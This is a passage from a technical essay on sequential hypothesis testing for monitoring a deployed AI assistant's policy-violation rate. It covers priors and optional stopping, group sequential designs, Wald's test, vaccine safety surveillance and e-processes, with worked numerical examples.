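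The 6% is a share of the experiments with no effect, while the 9% is a share of the declared effects and so depends on how common real effects are. Continuous testing detected 59.9% of the real effects. At these rates, if only 5% of the experiments had a real effect and the analysts still assumed even odds, about two thirds of their declared effects would be false. Deng and colleagues assume that the prior odds are known, and propose estimating them from a company's many earlier experiments. An AI developer has far fewer deployments to learn from, and its next model may not resemble the earlier ones.

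Sanborn and Hills agree in *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* that the Bayesian interpretation of the evidence does not depend on the stopping rule, but they are concerned that the rule can greatly increase the chance of finding evidence in a desired direction. Rouder repeated an example of this kind, in which the analyst compares a small positive effect with a small negative one when the true effect is zero. He replied that the odds mean nothing when both hypotheses are badly wrong.

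That reply leaves monitoring teams with a problem, because the true violation rate will rarely equal either of two chosen values. Suppose a team compares 1% with 2%. Each violation doubles the odds in favour of 2%, and each clean conversation lowers them by about 1%. At a true rate of about 1.44%, these effects cancel out on average, and the odds rise and fall without settling. They will eventually reach 10 to 1 in either direction, so a critic can wait until they favour 2% by that much, and a developer can wait until they favour 1%.

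### Priors that nobody believes

The promise of calibration assumes that the prior describes how true rates vary, or at least what the analyst believes about them. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) argues that most priors used in practice do neither. Analysts choose them by convention or to make calculations easy. With such priors, a stricter check is to fix a plausible true value and see whether the odds are still accurate.

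De Heide and Grünwald applied this check to a standard Bayesian test, using a simulated trial of a fertiliser that raised wheat's average height from 1 metre to 1.3. With a fixed sample size, the reported odds were slightly off. When they stopped at 10-to-1 odds or after 25 observations, the reported odds in the trials that stopped early were on average well above the actual odds. They accept that optional stopping is harmless to a Bayesian who truly believes the prior, but note that even Savage warned that such beliefs are often vague.

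De Heide and Grünwald's most relevant example for a violation rate is *Jeffreys' prior*, a common default for an unknown proportion. For a fixed sample size, it puts half its probability on rates above 50% and only about 6% on rates below 1%, which nobody would believe of a deployed assistant. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who were willing to use this prior whether they would accept a bet that is favourable under it, and most refused. They would have won 11 cents if the true proportion was within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and lost 100 cents if it was between 0.49 and 0.51.

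Jeffreys' prior also depends on the stopping rule, so a team that uses this default cannot claim that its stopping rule is irrelevant. Suppose the fourth violation turns up in the hundredth conversation. If the team had planned to grade 100 conversations, the posterior mean is 4.5%. If it had planned to stop at the fourth violation, the prior is different and the posterior mean is 4.0%.

### Who chooses the prior

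The usual prior for a violation rate is a *beta distribution*, which has two settings, a and b. They act roughly like violations and clean outputs that the team had already seen. After k violations in n conversations, the posterior is another beta distribution with settings a + k and b + n − k, and its average is (a + k)/(a + b + n). Suppose the first 100 conversations contain four violations, and three people start from different priors:

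| Prior (a, b) | Average rate before the data | Probability that the rate is at most 1%, before | Average rate after the data | Probability that the rate is at most 1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 499 | 0.2% | 99% | 0.8% | 71% |
| 1, 99 | 1% | 63% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 1, 1 | 50% | 1% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

A developer might defend the first prior by citing low violation rates in pre-release tests. A reviewer who starts from that prior would conclude that the assistant probably still meets the standard, while reviewers who start from either of the other two would want to act, even though all three applied Bayes' theorem correctly. If the developer both chooses the prior and decides when to publish, the calibration guarantee applies only to readers who share that prior.

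Rouder recommends reporting the Bayes factor, because people who began with different odds can still agree on how much the data should change them. But when a hypothesis covers more than one rate, the Bayes factor also depends on a prior over those rates. The four violations are 6.0 times as probable at a rate of 2% as at 1%. If the alternative to 1% is that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the data favour 1% by about 3 to 2, because most of those rates would typically produce far more than four violations. The developer and the reviewers would therefore have to agree on this prior in advance, just as they agree on the tolerated rate.

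Without such an agreement, a developer that stops at a favourable count can still claim that anyone who shares its prior should reach its conclusion, but not that its procedure rarely clears a system whose true rate is 1.1%. Similarly, a reviewer who stops at an alarming count can appeal to a shared prior but cannot claim that the procedure rarely raises false alarms.

Either of them can also recalculate the other's result from the raw counts with a different prior, without knowing the stopping rule. This works only if the counts include everything graded and the decision to stop used no other information relevant to the rate. If the developer stopped because of an unreported complaint, the timing itself is evidence that a Bayesian would have to take into account. Deng and colleagues also warn against repeatedly changing a feature and running a new test each time until one succeeds. A developer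 that adjusts a filter, restarts the count and publishes only the last result would be doing the same.

### Where the two sides agree

Some Bayes factors also provide a frequentist guarantee. If the null hypothesis specifies a single rate, such as exactly 1%, and that rate is true, the probability that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often reviewers check. This holds for any prior on the alternative, as long as the analyst fixes it beforehand. Such a Bayes factor is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A badly chosen prior delays detection of a bad system but does not raise the false alarm rate.

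The monitoring team's hypothesis, "at most 1%", covers many rates. If the team tests exactly 1% against a prior that lies entirely above 1%, the 1-in-20 limit also holds for all lower rates, because violations are rarer at those rates. If the team instead averages the likelihood over a prior on the acceptable rates, the limit holds only on average over that prior, and an assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% can exceed it.

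## Plans with scheduled looks: group sequential designs and Wald's test

Statisticians in clinical trials control the false alarm rate without a prior. In a *group sequential design*, they fix a total error rate before the trial starts, usually 5%, and divide it among a planned series of looks. The threshold at each look depends on its share of this error budget.

### Dividing the error budget

These are the best-known thresholds for five equally spaced looks, given as two-sided p-values:

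| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.84% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% | 5% |

Pocock's thresholds are the same at every look. O'Brien and Fleming require a deviation of 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors at look k of five, which is 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 at the last. Under the Haybittle–Peto rule, reviewers stop early only for an extreme result and test at the ordinary 5% level at the last look. The total error rate is slightly above 5%, but cannot exceed 5.4%, the sum of the significance levels used at the five looks.

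Making it easier to stop early requires more data. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* replanned a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with two interim looks. The trial would have needed 702 patients with thresholds of the O'Brien–Fleming type and 838 with thresholds of the Pocock type, which make early stops easier. A monitoring team may still prefer Pocock's thresholds, because users encounter more violations while the team waits for stronger evidence.

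All three sets assume that the team fixes the number of looks in advance, and the first two also assume equal spacing. Lan and DeMets removed these restrictions in 1983 with the *spending function*, which specifies how much of the error budget the team may have used by the time it has collected a fraction t of the planned data. The function rises from 0 to the full 5% as t goes from 0 to 1. *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* describes functions that approximate the classic thresholds. The Pocock version is 5% × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), and the O'Brien–Fleming version is 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. After 20% of the data, the Pocock version lets the team use 1.5 of the 5 percentage points, and the O'Brien–Fleming version only about 0.001.

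At each look, the team chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the accumulated false alarm rate within the amount released so far. Runs that have already raised an alarm count towards the total, so the calculation for a new look concerns only the runs that are still going. In the running example, suppose the team plans to grade 500 conversations over five days and releases one percentage point a day. At a true rate of 1%, the exact thresholds are:

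| Day | Error budget released | Violations needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm by this day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2% | 6 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 3% | 8 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 4% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 10 | 4.6% |

This schedule requires one more violation on days 1 and 3 than testing at 5% every day does, which lowers the false alarm rate from 6.4% to 4.6%. However, 500 conversations are too few to give the plan much power, and it detects a true rate of 2% only about 58% of the time.

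If the graders are ill on day 3, the team can skip that look, and the unused budget carries over to day 4. A look can also happen slightly earlier or later than planned. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* gives the example of a look planned at 50% of the data that takes place at 53%. The number of looks can also change, as *Adaptive designs in critical care trials* notes, but the guarantee holds only if the results don't influence when or how often the team looks.

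### Who sees the interim results

In many large trials, a *data monitoring committee* is the only group that sees the treatment groups compared while the trial is running. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, describes how such committees work. The sponsor, usually a drug company, appoints and pays the members, but they should have no role in running the trial and no other significant financial ties to the sponsor. A separate statistician prepares the comparison and presents it in a closed session. The sponsor may attend an open session on matters such as recruitment and data quality. The committee then recommends that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial. If it sees no reason for a change, it can report that in a single sentence.

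The secrecy guards against the change in behaviour that Pocock warned about. Sponsors or investigators who know the results might enrol different patients or assess outcomes less evenly. According to ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the body that coordinates drug rules internationally, such effects are hard to predict and impossible to adjust for. A sponsor that hasn't seen the interim results can also change the trial in response to outside news without anyone suspecting that those results prompted the change.

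This arrangement would be harder to apply to a deployed AI system, because the developer holds the logs and needs to see violations to fix them. The drug industry group PhRMA raised a similar objection, telling the FDA that sponsors' teams need access to the data throughout exploratory early trials, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The FDA's draft allows a separate group to review serious individual events and suggests a firewall between that group and the people running the trial. A developer could similarly send individual violations to a repair team and the running count only to a committee. Repairs would change the violation rate, so the committee would need to know when they happened.

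*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* recommends that thresholds generally not be binding, because a trial's monitoring committee has to weigh them against everything else it knows. A reviewer of an AI system would need the same freedom, for instance if one violation were so severe that the count hardly mattered.

### Intervals and estimates after an early stop

A group sequential plan can also provide confidence intervals. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. *Repeated confidence intervals*, developed by Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull, replace 1.96 with the plan's threshold for each look. The probability that all the intervals contain the true rate is then 95%.

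Suppose a team plans five looks, one after every 1,000 conversations, and has found 40 violations by the second. The estimate is 2%, with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points:

| Interval at the second look | Multiplier | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 1.39% to 2.61% |
| Repeated, Pocock | 2.41 | 1.24% to 2.76% |
| Repeated, O'Brien–Fleming | 3.23 | 0.99% to 3.01% |

With Pocock's thresholds the team could rule out a rate of 1%, but with O'Brien and Fleming's it would have to continue. Repeated intervals remain valid even if reviewers stop at a scheduled look for an unplanned reason, because the guarantee covers every scheduled look.

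The estimate needs a separate correction for the bias that early stopping causes. A common method is to find the true rate at which the plan's average estimate would equal the one the team obtained. In the earlier example, a team grades at most two outputs and stops at the first violation. If the true rate is p, the average reported rate is 1.5p − 0.5p². A team that saw a clean output and then a violation would report 50%, and solving 1.5p − 0.5p² = 0.5 gives a corrected estimate of 38%.

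This correction removes only part of the bias. At a true rate of 10%, it lowers the average estimate from 14.5% to 13.4%. The only estimate in this example that is unbiased at every true rate is 100% if the first output is a violation and 0% otherwise, so a team whose first violation was the second output would have to report 0%. ICH recommends weighing bias against variability, but generally expects little or no bias in a trial's main estimate.

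More data often arrive after the decision to stop. In a Brazilian trial of clot removal for stroke, described in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, the researchers stopped at the first planned look, with results from 174 of 690 intended patients. They had already enrolled 47 more. Including those 47 changed the estimated odds ratio, which measures the benefit, only from 2.24 to 2.28. ICH asks sponsors to report both analyses. A monitoring team could likewise grade the conversations it had already sampled when it stopped, and report the rate with and without them.

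### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

During the Second World War, Wald developed a test that allows a look after every observation. It compares two specific rates and stops when the data favour one of them strongly enough. In the running example, the rates are the tolerated rate of 1% and the rate of concern, 2%. The team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a true rate of 2%.

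The test tracks the *likelihood ratio* of a 2% violation rate to a 1% rate, which for two specific rates is the same as the Bayes factor. Each violation doubles the ratio, and each clean conversation multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. The team raises an alarm if the ratio reaches an upper bound A, accepts the 1% rate if it falls to a lower bound B, and otherwise grades another conversation.

Any sequence of grades that ends at the upper bound is at least A times as probable at 2% as at 1%, so the total chance of an alarm is also at least A times as high at 2% as at 1%. The team wants these chances to be 90% and 5%, so A can be at most 90/5 = 18. Similarly, any sequence that ends at the lower bound is at most B times as probable at 2% as at 1%. The team wants a 10% chance of ending there at 2% and a 95% chance at 1%, so B must be at least 10/95, or about 0.105. Wald used these limiting values as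 the bounds.

The ratio usually jumps slightly past a bound instead of landing on it, so the actual error rates differ from the targets. The false alarm rate cannot exceed 5.6%, and the chance of a miss cannot exceed 10.5%.

Logarithms turn the multiplications into additions. The bounds become 2.89 and −2.25, each violation adds 0.693, and each clean conversation subtracts 0.0102. If the team finds no violations at all, the test ends in favour of 1% after 222 conversations. A single violation offsets about 68 clean conversations. Four violations can never trigger an alarm on their own, because they add only 2.77, but five will if they occur within the first 61 conversations. At selected points, the test ends at these counts:

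| Conversations graded | Decide for 1% at or below | Raise an alarm at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | not possible | 6 |
| 300 | 1 | 9 |
| 500 | 4 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 19 |

The test takes about 640 conversations on average if the true rate is 1% and 610 if it is 2%, according to Wald's approximations, which ignore the jumps past the bounds. A single test with the same error rates would need roughly 1,240. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates has a smaller average sample size at either of the two rates.

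The test takes longer when the true rate is between 1% and 2%. At about 1.44%, where the evidence from violations and clean conversations tends to cancel out, it takes about 925 conversations on average and raises an alarm in roughly 44% of runs. An assistant with this rate breaks the standard, but the test decides in favour of 1% more often than not, so that decision supports only the claim that the rate is below 2%. The test also has no maximum length, so a team with a limited grading budget has to set one and should treat a run that reaches it without a decision as inconclusive.

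### Vaccine safety surveillance

Regulators have the same problem with vaccines already in use, whose rare side effects may appear only after millions of people have received a dose. Vaccine surveillance is the closest precedent for monitoring a released AI system, because the product stays on the market while evidence accumulates. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), pioneered weekly testing of health records. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes the system's first use, which monitored a new meningitis vaccine for adolescents with weekly data from eight health plans.

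The project used the *maximized sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT, which Kulldorff and colleagues described in 2011. Wald's test requires a specific rate of concern, and Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, warn that it is very sensitive to that choice. MaxSPRT instead compares the tolerated rate with whichever higher rate fits the data best. If c is the number of events so far and μ is the number expected at the tolerated rate, the logarithm of the ratio is

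μ − c + c × ln(c/μ)

whenever c exceeds μ, and 0 otherwise.

Choosing the best-fitting rate after seeing the data makes a high ratio more likely, so Wald's bounds no longer apply. The critical value must come from a numerical calculation, which requires a planned end to monitoring. For a 5% false alarm rate, the critical value is 3.47 if monitoring ends at 10 expected events, 3.63 at 20 and 4.32 at 1,000.

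In the running example, one violation is expected per day, so a limit of 20 expected events is reached after 20 days. On day 5, 12 violations give a test statistic of 3.51, just short of an alarm, and 13 give 4.42, which triggers one. Kulldorff and Silva's tables show that this plan has 92% power at twice the tolerated rate and that its alarms come after 7 days on average. At 1.5 times the tolerated rate, the power is only 45%, but extending the limit to 50 days would raise it to 80%. The figures are based on a Poisson distribution for the counts, which is a good approximation for rates this low.

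A continuous test can raise an alarm after a single event if it occurs early enough. Kulldorff and Silva examined the effect of requiring a minimum number of events before an alarm. The requirement saves some of the error budget for later, which lowers the critical value. With a minimum of six events, power at twice the tolerated rate rises from 92% to 95%, and the average time to an alarm falls from 6.96 to 6.57 expected events. Kulldorff and Silva also explain that surveillance has different priorities from a trial because continuing for a few more months costs little, but a late alarm leaves the whole population exposed to the harm for longer. The same priorities apply to a widely used assistant, although grading its outputs may cost more than reading existing health records.

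Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, applied the method month by month to records of more than 43 million vaccinated people. The test raised alarms for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in April 2021 and for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in September 2021, both before the regulator took safety measures. It raised none for heart attacks or for an intestinal condition included as a check because vaccines are not thought to cause it. However, the researchers ran the analysis afterwards and chose outcomes whose links to the vaccines were already known. The study therefore shows that the method is feasible on a national scale, but provides less evidence about how officials would have acted on the alarms at the time.

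The hardest problems in this field have often been with the data. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial run in which an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. Recorded seizure rates had been rising, probably because the health plans had become better at collecting data. An AI monitoring team compares its count with an agreed rate, so it needs no historical baseline, but if its judge model becomes stricter, the count could rise and mislead the team in the same way.

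Records can also change after a test has used them. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, propose setting a maximum number of likely corrections in advance and choosing thresholds that keep the false alarm rate below 5% even if all of them occur. Regrading causes the same problem in AI monitoring. In the five-day plan above, five violations on the first day raise an alarm. If a second grader then decides that one of them was harmless, four remain, one short of the threshold. A threshold of four would have had a false alarm rate of 1.8%, almost twice the budget for that day.

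### What breaks a scheduled plan

The 5% limit applies only to alarms raised under the plan. If reviewers also withdraw systems because a count below the threshold worries them, the plan does not limit how often they withdraw acceptable systems. Such a withdrawal may still be right, but reviewers cannot use the plan's error rate to justify it.

Stopping without an alarm only reduces power, but continuing past a planned stop can raise the false alarm rate. Some plans use lower alarm thresholds on the assumption that runs with reassuring results will end early. ICH warns that these plans no longer control the error rate if the sponsor continues anyway. Wald's upper bound of 18 relies on the same assumption. A team that wants to be free to continue after reaching the lower bound should use an upper bound of 20, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% whether or not the team continues.

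A spending function is valid only if looks are not added because the results are worrying. Suppose a team plans a single two-sided 5% test but secretly checks the data halfway through. If the halfway p-value is below 2.5%, the team declares the check an interim look, assigns it half the error budget and raises an alarm. Otherwise it doesn't mention the check and uses the full 5% at the end. Each test would be acceptable under some plan fixed beforehand, but the combined procedure has a false alarm rate of 6.4%.

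Continuing past the planned end raises the false alarm rate, because the single planned test already used all of the allowed 5%. If that test finds nothing and the team doubles the sample and tests again at 5%, it has in effect taken two looks, and its false alarm rate is 8%, as in Pocock's table.

Statisticians can change a plan before the final look. They first calculate the probability, given the data so far, that the original plan would still produce a false alarm. Any new plan for the remaining data is acceptable if its false alarm rate is no higher than that probability. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, show that such methods are formally equivalent to tests based on e-values, which let reviewers stop at any time. Adaptive designs are usually built to use the whole error budget, while e-value methods prioritize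 the freedom to continue.

That difference is the main reason to choose a scheduled plan when the schedule is realistic. On day 5 of the running example, the five-look plan raises an alarm at 10 violations. A test that stops whenever the likelihood ratio of 2% to 1% reaches 20 requires 12, because it must also allow for any number of later looks. If an outside evaluator has a four-month contract, a fixed grading budget and monthly meetings where a committee sees the count, a test that allows unlimited looks would waste power.

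A scheduled plan is less suitable for a deployment with no end date. The team could start a new plan every month, but if each has a 5% false alarm rate and uses fresh data, an assistant whose rate is exactly at the limit has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. The team could also divide a single 5% false alarm rate over the year, leaving about 0.4% for each month. Either way, the guarantee holds only if reviewers keep to the schedule, even when the count alarms them.

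## E-processes: evidence that may be inspected at any time

A monitoring team that cannot decide in advance when it will check the data needs a measure of evidence that stays valid whenever reviewers decide to act. An e-process is such a measure. It can be thought of as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that the assistant meets its standard. If the hypothesis is true, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler is unlikely to get rich. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the hypothesis, however often people check the balance.

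### Betting against a rate of 1%

The team starts with a wealth of 1 in imaginary money. Before grading each conversation, it chooses a stake L, which must be at least 0. It then grades the conversation and multiplies its wealth by

1 + L(x − 0.01),

where x is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean conversation. With a stake of 10, for example, a violation multiplies the wealth by 10.9 and a clean conversation multiplies it by 0.9. The stake cannot exceed 100, because a clean conversation would then push the wealth below zero. The team may change the stake from one conversation to the next and use everything it has seen so far, but it has to fix the stake before it knows the next grade.

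If the next conversation has probability p of being a violation, the expected factor is 1 + L(p − 0.01). Under the hypothesis, p is at most 0.01, so the expected factor is at most 1 for any permitted stake. The team's expected wealth after the next conversation is therefore at most its current wealth. Since the team started with 1, its expected wealth after any number of conversations is at most 1.

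Expected wealth is still at most 1 if the team stops betting, because stopping is the same as continuing with a stake of 0, which is permitted. This holds for any stopping rule that uses only past results, even if nobody has written the rule down. The argument requires only that, given everything seen so far, the next conversation has at most a 1% chance of being a violation, so the conversations need not be independent.

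An *e-value* is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The team's running wealth is an e-process because it is an e-value whenever the team stops. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain that the "e" stands for both evidence and expectation. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis, as a small p-value is.

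An ordinary significance test is also a bet of this kind. Glenn Shafer points out in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) that a 5% test is an all-or-nothing bet, which pays 20 times the stake if the result is significant and nothing otherwise. A gambler who loses it has no money left to bet. The team in the example makes many small bets instead, so it still has money to bet after a disappointing week.

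### The alarm at a wealth of 20

For a false alarm rate of 5%, the team raises an alarm as soon as its wealth reaches 20. By *Ville's inequality*, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c.

To prove this, suppose the team stops betting when its wealth reaches 20 or after n conversations, whichever comes first. Its expected wealth at that point is at most 1. Its wealth is at least 20 in runs that reach 20 and at least 0 in the rest, so its expected wealth is also at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20 within n conversations. That probability is therefore at most 1/20. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is also at most 1/20. The limit covers every look, including any that somebody adds because the count is worrying.

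### Betting on 2%

The inequality holds for any permitted stakes, but a poor choice makes it hard to detect a bad system. To detect a true rate of 2%, the team uses a stake of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Its wealth then equals the likelihood ratio in Wald's test, which doubles with each violation and shrinks by about 1% with each clean conversation, but there is no lower bound at which the team must stop. After k violations in n conversations, the wealth is

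2ᵏ × (0.98/0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

After 500 conversations, the wealth is about 14 with 11 violations and about 29 with 12, so an alarm at that point requires 12 violations, compared with 10 for a single planned test.

Allowing unlimited looks also gives a larger p-value here. With 11 violations in 500 conversations, the ordinary p-value is 1.3%. Dividing 1 by the highest wealth so far gives an *anytime-valid p-value*, which has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 5% if the hypothesis is true. If the team's highest wealth so far is 14, this p-value is 7%.

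At a true rate of exactly 1%, expected wealth stays at 1, but wealth falls in most runs. A run with the expected five violations in 500 conversations ends with a wealth of 0.21, while a few runs with unusually many violations keep the average at 1. At a true rate of 2%, wealth typically grows by almost half every 100 conversations. The alarm is then certain to sound eventually, on average after between 765 and 943 conversations.

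The actual false alarm rate is somewhat below 5%. The alarm always comes at a violation, which doubles the wealth, so the wealth is then between 20 and 40. As in Wald's argument, a sequence of grades that ends with a wealth of 30 is 30 times as probable when the violation rate is 2% as when it is 1%. Since the alarm is certain at a violation rate of 2%, its probability at a rate of 1% is between 2.5% and 5%.

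Wealth can also fall again after an alarm. The alarm remains valid, because Ville's inequality limits the probability, under the null hypothesis, that wealth ever reaches the alarm threshold. But the peak wealth is not an e-value, since its expected value under the null can exceed 1. Any further calculation should therefore use the wealth at the time of stopping.

### Betting that the rate is below 1%

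Low wealth in this game does not show that the assistant is acceptable. To support that claim, the team has to bet against the opposite hypothesis, that the violation rate is at least 1%. It opens a second account with a starting wealth of 1 and uses the same formula with a negative stake, so clean conversations earn money and violations lose it. For the same reason as before, expected wealth cannot grow if the rate is 1% or higher.

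Suppose the team bets on a rate of 0.25%, which corresponds to a stake of about −0.76. Each clean conversation multiplies the wealth in this safety account by 0.9975/0.99, or about 1.0076, and each violation divides it by 4. With no violations, the wealth reaches 20 after 397 conversations. A single planned test needs 299 clean conversations, because an assistant with a violation rate of 1% has just under a 5% chance of producing that many in a row.

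The team could also reach 20 after 299 clean conversations by betting on a rate of exactly zero, but a single violation would then permanently wipe out its wealth. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it. The team's more cautious bet takes 98 more conversations but leaves it some wealth after a violation. It then needs about 184 more clean conversations to recover, so one violation raises the total from 397 to 582. A test planned to allow for one violation needs 473.

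The two accounts have the following wealth after 500 conversations:

| Violations | Alarm account (betting on 2%) | Safety account (betting on 0.25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 1 | 0.013 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 0.0006 |
| 11 | 14 | 0.00001 |
| 12 | 29 | below 0.00001 |

At this point, any count from 1 to 11 leaves both accounts below 20. Five violations in 500 is the average for an assistant at the 1% limit. The alarm account then has a wealth of 0.21, which a team without the safety account might find reassuring. The safety account has only 0.04, so the data don't support the claim that the rate is below 1%.

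More data will not always lead to a decision, because both accounts tend to shrink if the true rate is between about 0.54% and 1.44%. An assistant with a rate of 1.2% breaks the standard, yet the chance that the alarm account ever reaches 20 is at most 21%, however long the team monitors it. Betting on 1.2% would eventually detect this assistant, but it would take about 16,000 conversations on average, or more than five months at 100 a day.

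*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) also uses a pair of opposed accounts. In its audits, a tester searches for a type of input on which a system performs badly, choosing each new case based on earlier results. One e-process tests the hypothesis that no sufficiently common type of input falls below a target score. The other tests the hypothesis that the tester's strategy will eventually find one that does. If the second e-process reaches its threshold, the system has passed only that tester's audit. In the paper's simulations, testers with a weak sampling plan often passed systems that had a real weakness. Random sampling in the running example avoids this problem for the overall rate, but not for a rare kind of conversation that the sample hardly includes.

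### Adapting the bets

The team does not know the true rate, so it does not know which bet is best. Choosing the stake with the highest expected wealth can carry a high risk of ruin. At a true rate of 2%, that stake is the maximum of 100, which doubles expected wealth with every conversation. It multiplies the wealth by 100 after a violation but reduces it to zero after a clean conversation, so the chance of ruin at the first bet is 98%.

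Researchers usually maximise the expected logarithm of the wealth instead, an idea John Kelly published in 1956. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, so their average determines how fast wealth grows in the long run. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this criterion also rules out any bet that could lose everything. If the true rate is 2%, the best bet by this criterion is the one on 2%.

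When the rate is unknown, the team can estimate it as it goes. For example, it could add 2 to the number of violations so far, add 100 to the number of conversations so far, and bet on the first total divided by the second. It would start by betting on 2%. If the first 100 conversations included five violations, it would then bet on 7/200, or 3.5%. If they included none, the estimate would be 1%, and the team would stop betting until violations pushed the estimate back above 1%. The added 2 and 100 keep early bets from depending too heavily on a few grades. Wald mentioned such adaptive bets in passing in 1947, and Zhou and colleagues use them in their audits.

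The team can instead divide its initial wealth among several bets and add up the results, which gives a *mixture*. Suppose it puts half on 2% and half on 5%. With five violations in the first 100 conversations, the bet on 2% alone would have a wealth of 12, but the mixture has 37 and raises an alarm. The mixture is slower to raise an alarm if the true rate is closer to 2%. After 500 conversations, it requires 13 violations, compared with 12 for the bet on 2% alone, because the half placed on 5% has lost most of its value. The loss is limited because an equal mixture always has at least half the wealth that the better bet would have alone.

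A team can also spread its wealth over every rate above 1%, which produces one of the Bayes factors described earlier. Here the prior sets how the wealth is divided, and it doesn't have to reflect what anyone believes about the rate.

A team has to choose any of these strategies before the grades come in. With five violations in the first 100 conversations, a bet on 5% would have done best, turning 1 into 62, but a team that had bet on 2% cannot claim that result. Ramdas and colleagues use the term *e-hacking* for trying many betting strategies on the same data and reporting only the most profitable. The vaccine test MaxSPRT does use the rate that best fits the data, so it requires a wealth of 32 to 75 instead of 20.

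### Evidence from several studies

E-values from successive studies can be combined by multiplying them. Suppose the developer's team uses up its grading budget with a wealth of 5. That result prompts an outside evaluator to grade a fresh sample from the same assistant, turning a wealth of 1 into 6. Neither result alone justifies an alarm, but their product, 30, does. It is the wealth the evaluator would have reached by starting with the developer's 5 instead of 1. If the hypothesis is true, the second study does not increase the wealth on average, whatever the first one found, so the expected product is at most 1.

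This remains true even though the evaluator started only because the first result looked promising. Ter Schure and Grünwald used this property, which Ramdas and colleagues describe, to build a method for combining clinical trials. Researchers can update the combined result after every new observation and use it to decide whether to start, extend or end individual trials.

The team can multiply e-values only if each one comes from new data. If two judge models grade the same conversations, their e-values are not separate evidence, and the product can have an expected value far above 1. The team can instead average the two with weights fixed in advance, because the average is always an e-value for the hypothesis that both rates are acceptable.

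Averaging also shows why a single large account is weaker evidence when a team watches many metrics. Shafer considers a scientist who stakes $1 on each of 20 chemicals, loses the first 19 bets and wins $20 on the last. She has broken even, so she has no evidence that any chemical works. A monitoring team that keeps separate accounts for 20 categories of misbehaviour, and reports whichever one reaches 20, is in a similar position. To limit the chance of any false alarm across all the categories to 5%, it would have to wait until an account reaches 400.

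### Choosing the error level after seeing the data

Reviewers usually have more to decide than whether to raise an alarm. They might add a filter, restrict the assistant to certain customers or withdraw it, and they will want stronger evidence for a more drastic step. They may also not know which steps are available until they have the results.

Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, shows that p-values are unreliable for such decisions. His example is a vaccination campaign that could cover more or fewer people, but the same figures can be used for an assistant. Suppose that, for an assistant that meets the standard, adding a filter causes a needless loss of 20 units, restricting access a loss of 100, and withdrawal a loss of 500. The reviewers want the expected loss from needless action to be at most 1 unit. They might take the most drastic step for which the p-value times the loss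 is at most 1, which means adding a filter if the p-value is 5% or lower, restricting access if it is 1% or lower, and withdrawing the assistant if it is 0.2% or lower.

If the hypothesis is true and every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the expected loss is

(0.05 − 0.01) × 20 + (0.01 − 0.002) × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6,

well over twice the limit. With more steps to choose from, it can grow without bound.

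In another of Grünwald's examples, the data also determine which step the decision-makers are offered. He puts the expected loss at three times the limit, but this appears to be an error because his calculation includes actions taken at p-values between 1% and 2%, which his rule would not permit. The correct figure is still double the limit.

With e-values, the reviewers take the most drastic step whose loss is no greater than the team's wealth. The loss then never exceeds the wealth, and since the expected wealth is at most 1, so is the expected loss. This holds for any number of steps, even if someone proposed them after seeing the data. In the running example, after 500 conversations, 12 violations would justify a filter, 14 a restriction and 17 a withdrawal. Grünwald proves that any rule with this protection either is of this type or can be improved by one that is.

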